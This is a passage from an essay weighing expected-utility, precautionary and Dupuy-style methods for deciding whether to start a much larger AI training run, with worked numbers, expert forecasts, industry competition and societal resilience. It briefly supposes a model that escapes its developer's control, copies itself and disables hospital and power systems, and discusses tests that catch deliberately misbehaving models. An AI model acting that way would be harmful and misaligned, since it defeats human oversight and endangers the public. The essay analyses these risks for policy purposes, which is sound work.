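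Dupuy's third charge was that people know about a catastrophe but cannot believe in it. The leaders of AI companies are an unusually good test of this claim because they have warned of the danger themselves. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they continued to build more powerful models afterwards.

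The signatories accepted the sentence but continued developing the technology, which strongly illustrates Dupuy's argument. Amodei gives another explanation in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He thinks this works far better if the company is among the leaders. Someone who fully believes in the danger could reason this way, so continued development does not prove that the signatories don't believe in it.

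Amodei lists decisions that cost the company business, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, which he says it adopted because trials had given concerning results. This is some evidence that its leaders believe the warnings, since a company that did not would have had less reason to pay for the safeguards. Critics can answer that an expensive measure may still be far too small, and that a person who wants to stay in a race will find the argument for staying unusually persuasive. The evidence therefore does not settle whether leaders disbelieve the warnings, but competition explains their behaviour at least as well as disbelief does.

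### Starting a much larger training run

Suppose that a developer could start a training run ten times larger than any before it. A success would be worth 100 to everyone affected, and a catastrophe would cost 100,000. If the developer first spends a year on safety research, the benefits come later and are worth only 80, but the research halves the chance of catastrophe, *p*. The options are then worth roughly:

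- start now: 100 − 100,000*p*
- wait a year: 80 − 50,000*p*
- cancel: 0

Under **expected utility**, the developer should start now if *p* is below 0.04%, wait if it is between 0.04% and 0.16%, and cancel if it is higher. This rule gives a definite answer and counts the losses from delay. To apply it, the developer needs the chance of catastrophe, the effect of a year's research on that chance, and a value for the catastrophe.

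Experts disagree about the first by more than the width of the middle range. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among specialists on AI risk and 0.38% among people with an excellent record of forecasting other events. If this run accounts for a tenth of that risk, the developer should start now according to the forecasters' estimate (0.038%) but cancel according to the specialists' (0.3%). A verbal rating such as "low" could describe either figure.

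How bad people judge the catastrophe to be matters just as much. People who care about all the generations that extinction would prevent might consider it a thousand times worse. By their valuation, the developer should start now only if *p* is below one in 2.5 million, and no test could establish that.

A developer that considers only itself would also reach a different answer using expected utility. If the company is worth 5,000, it cannot lose more than that. If it kept the entire benefit, it would start at once at any *p* below 0.8%, which is twenty times the limit when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

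**Proportionate precaution** requires less information. Officials or managers need a plausible account of how the run could end in disaster, a target level of protection, and some idea of which measures protect better than others. They would probably tell the developer to proceed in stages, pause at set points, test the model, limit what it can do inside the company, and let outsiders check the results. Before the run begins, the developer would also write down which results would make it stop.

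Suppose these stages cost 5 and the tests have probability *c* of catching a dangerous model in time to prevent the harm. The staged run is then worth 95 − 100,000*p*(1 − *c*). The table gives the value of each option under both estimates.

| Chance of catastrophe | Start now | Wait a year | Stages, tests catch 80% | Stages, tests catch 20% | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.038% | 62 | 61 | 87 | 65 | 0 |
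| 0.3% | −200 | −70 | 35 | −145 | 0 |

Proportionate precaution is most useful when the tests are good, because the staged run is then the best option under both estimates and the developer can choose it without deciding who is right about *p*. With poor tests, the developer should still proceed in stages if the forecasters are right but cancel if the specialists are. Under the specialists' estimate, the staged run is worth starting only if the tests catch at least 68% of dangerous models.

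So the weak point is now the quality of the tests rather than the probability of catastrophe. That is an improvement, because researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave and count how many their colleagues detect. Anthropic cites experience with deliberately adversarial training processes. But a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one whose misbehavior nobody planned. The sudden changes with scale that Anthropic mentions could also occur between two checkpoints. The rule fails if nobody can say how good the tests are, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

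Ongoing normative assessment requires an image of the disaster that the developer, its competitors, the government and the public all find repulsive and credible. It doesn't require a test or a probability for the disaster. They might agree, for example, that the new model will escape its developer's control, copy itself to other computers and disable the systems on which hospitals and power stations depend. Everyone would then plan around this future and keep revising it as the training run proceeds.

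The procedure can't settle the choice between the options, just as it couldn't with the two flood barriers. Cancelling the run, spending a year on research, and running it in stages with good tests could all satisfy Dupuy's formula, and a developer that starts immediately and hires more security staff could claim to satisfy it too. The other two methods at least identify what the developer would need to find out.

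It could still help the developer prepare. Some companies already hold a *premortem*, an exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which team members imagine that their project has failed and write down why. A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington provides some support for this. People gave longer explanations of an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. This is one of the few findings that favour Dupuy's fixed future over an ordinary conditional warning.

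A team that took a catastrophic run as given might therefore think of failures that its tests do not cover, and could turn some of its explanations into new tests. But longer explanations are not necessarily better. The exercise also takes an afternoon and needs only the team's cooperation, so it is much smaller than the procedure Dupuy and Grinbaum had in mind.

### Competitors without a shared future

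French planning worked, to the extent that it did, because firms agreed on a future they all wanted. The White House accord is the closest AI developers and governments have recently come to such an agreement. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. These terms are much closer to the hopeful version of Dupuy and Grinbaum's formula than to the catastrophic one.

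Others want the opposite image. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would have to include China, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down this cooperation within days of the accord. Even within one country, groups may fear different catastrophes. A government that treats a rival's victory in the race as its fixed future will want its own companies to train larger models sooner, and the procedure would support that choice.

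Secrecy makes a shared image of the danger even harder to reach. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. If Anthropic is right, the public cannot examine the most credible picture of the danger without bringing the danger closer. Even if the evidence had been published, it might not have produced agreement, because METR describes much of it as open to several plausible interpretations.

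The 2022 tournament is a discouraging precedent for Dupuy and Grinbaum's hope that taking part will bring the parties together. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds, and the specialists and the forecasters ended almost as far apart on AI as they began.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe is possible at all. Dupuy described the same deadlock over nanotechnology in 2004. Opponents warned of tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed all living things. He said this frightened only people who thought such machines could exist, and everyone else could shrug it off. His own procedure does not solve this problem, because it requires an image of catastrophe that everyone finds credible.

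The other two methods work better when experts disagree. If half the experts consider a catastrophic training run impossible and the other half put the chance at 0.3%, a developer that gives both groups equal weight arrives at 0.15% and should wait a year. Under proportionate precaution, the sceptics only have to accept that the evidence for the danger is good enough to justify testing, not that the danger is real.

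Competition weakens every method, since a developer that waits may let a less careful one go first. The training-run example can also illustrate Amodei's argument. Suppose that each rival is planning an equally dangerous run, and that a company at the frontier can persuade each of them to adopt safeguards that remove a tenth of the danger. By waiting, the company halves the danger of its own run but loses this influence. Starting is therefore safer for the world than waiting only if there are more than five rivals.

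This shows that the argument can be valid, but it depends on a figure that nobody has measured. A company that wants to start will tend to overestimate its influence. The argument also assumes that rivals will go ahead at the same speed whatever the company does, although a larger run by one company often gives another a reason to hurry. A rule binding all of them would remove the dilemma, which is a reason to choose laws over company policies, whichever method legislators prefer.

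The loss from waiting is also uncertain. The example puts society's loss from a year's delay at 20. The company may lose much more because customers will go to its competitors, but society does not lose what the competitors gain. Society's loss depends on how quickly people could have used the new model. Suppose the model would discover promising drugs, but hospitals already have more candidates than they can test. Patients would then lose little from the delay, though they would lose more if testing became faster.

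### Preparing society instead

This gap between what a model can do and what people manage to do with it is central to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will be set by people and organisations, which adapt more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

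Kapoor and colleagues object to critics of the AI industry who rely mainly on slowing the technology down. They argue that these critics share the industry's assumption that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They concede that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Society therefore needs defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model. They consider *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. It could mean repairing software faster, checking orders for synthetic DNA or keeping hospitals running without their computers.

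In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no suitable class of past events and no well-tested theory from which to derive a number. They concluded that governments should prefer measures that are useful whichever forecast is right. Dupuy starts from much the same premise but concludes that people should treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future.

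In the training-run example, suppose that preparations cut the damage from a catastrophe from 100,000 to 10,000. The developer should then start now if *p* is below 0.4%, and both the forecasters' and the specialists' estimates are below that. Their dispute remains unsettled, but it matters less with resilience in place. Resilience also requires no agreement among competitors, since a hospital can protect itself from an attack whichever company's model the attacker uses.

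By the same figures, the preparations can also raise the expected damage, because they turn the specialists' estimate from a reason to cancel the run into a reason to start it. At that estimate, the expected damage from starting is 30, which is far below the 300 from starting unprepared but above the zero from cancelling. If resilience makes developers more willing to take risks, society gets some of its benefit as faster progress instead of safety. That may be a good exchange, but the people who bear the remaining danger should have a say in it.

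Governments have also been reluctant to pay for resilience, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which sets out the drawbacks of stronger measures such as restricting what companies may release. Dupuy's approach may help counter this reluctance, because people prepare more readily for an attack when they assume, as the London police commissioner did, that one will get through. Towns and hospitals can rehearse for a disaster without agreeing on who might cause it.

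How long society has to prepare depends largely on how fast AI comes to do AI research. Kapoor and colleagues point to a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. On well-specified tasks, however, METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress on open-ended research follows, society will have less time to prepare than Kapoor and colleagues hope, although hospitals and power companies will not necessarily change any faster.

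In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but considers this the wrong question. The critic cares more about whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Dupuy had nearly the same worry about nanotechnology, and stronger power grids do not address it.

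A society cannot recover from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. If preparations reduce the damage from most disasters but not from extinction, they don't change the calculation for the worst case, and the developer still has to decide whether to start the run.
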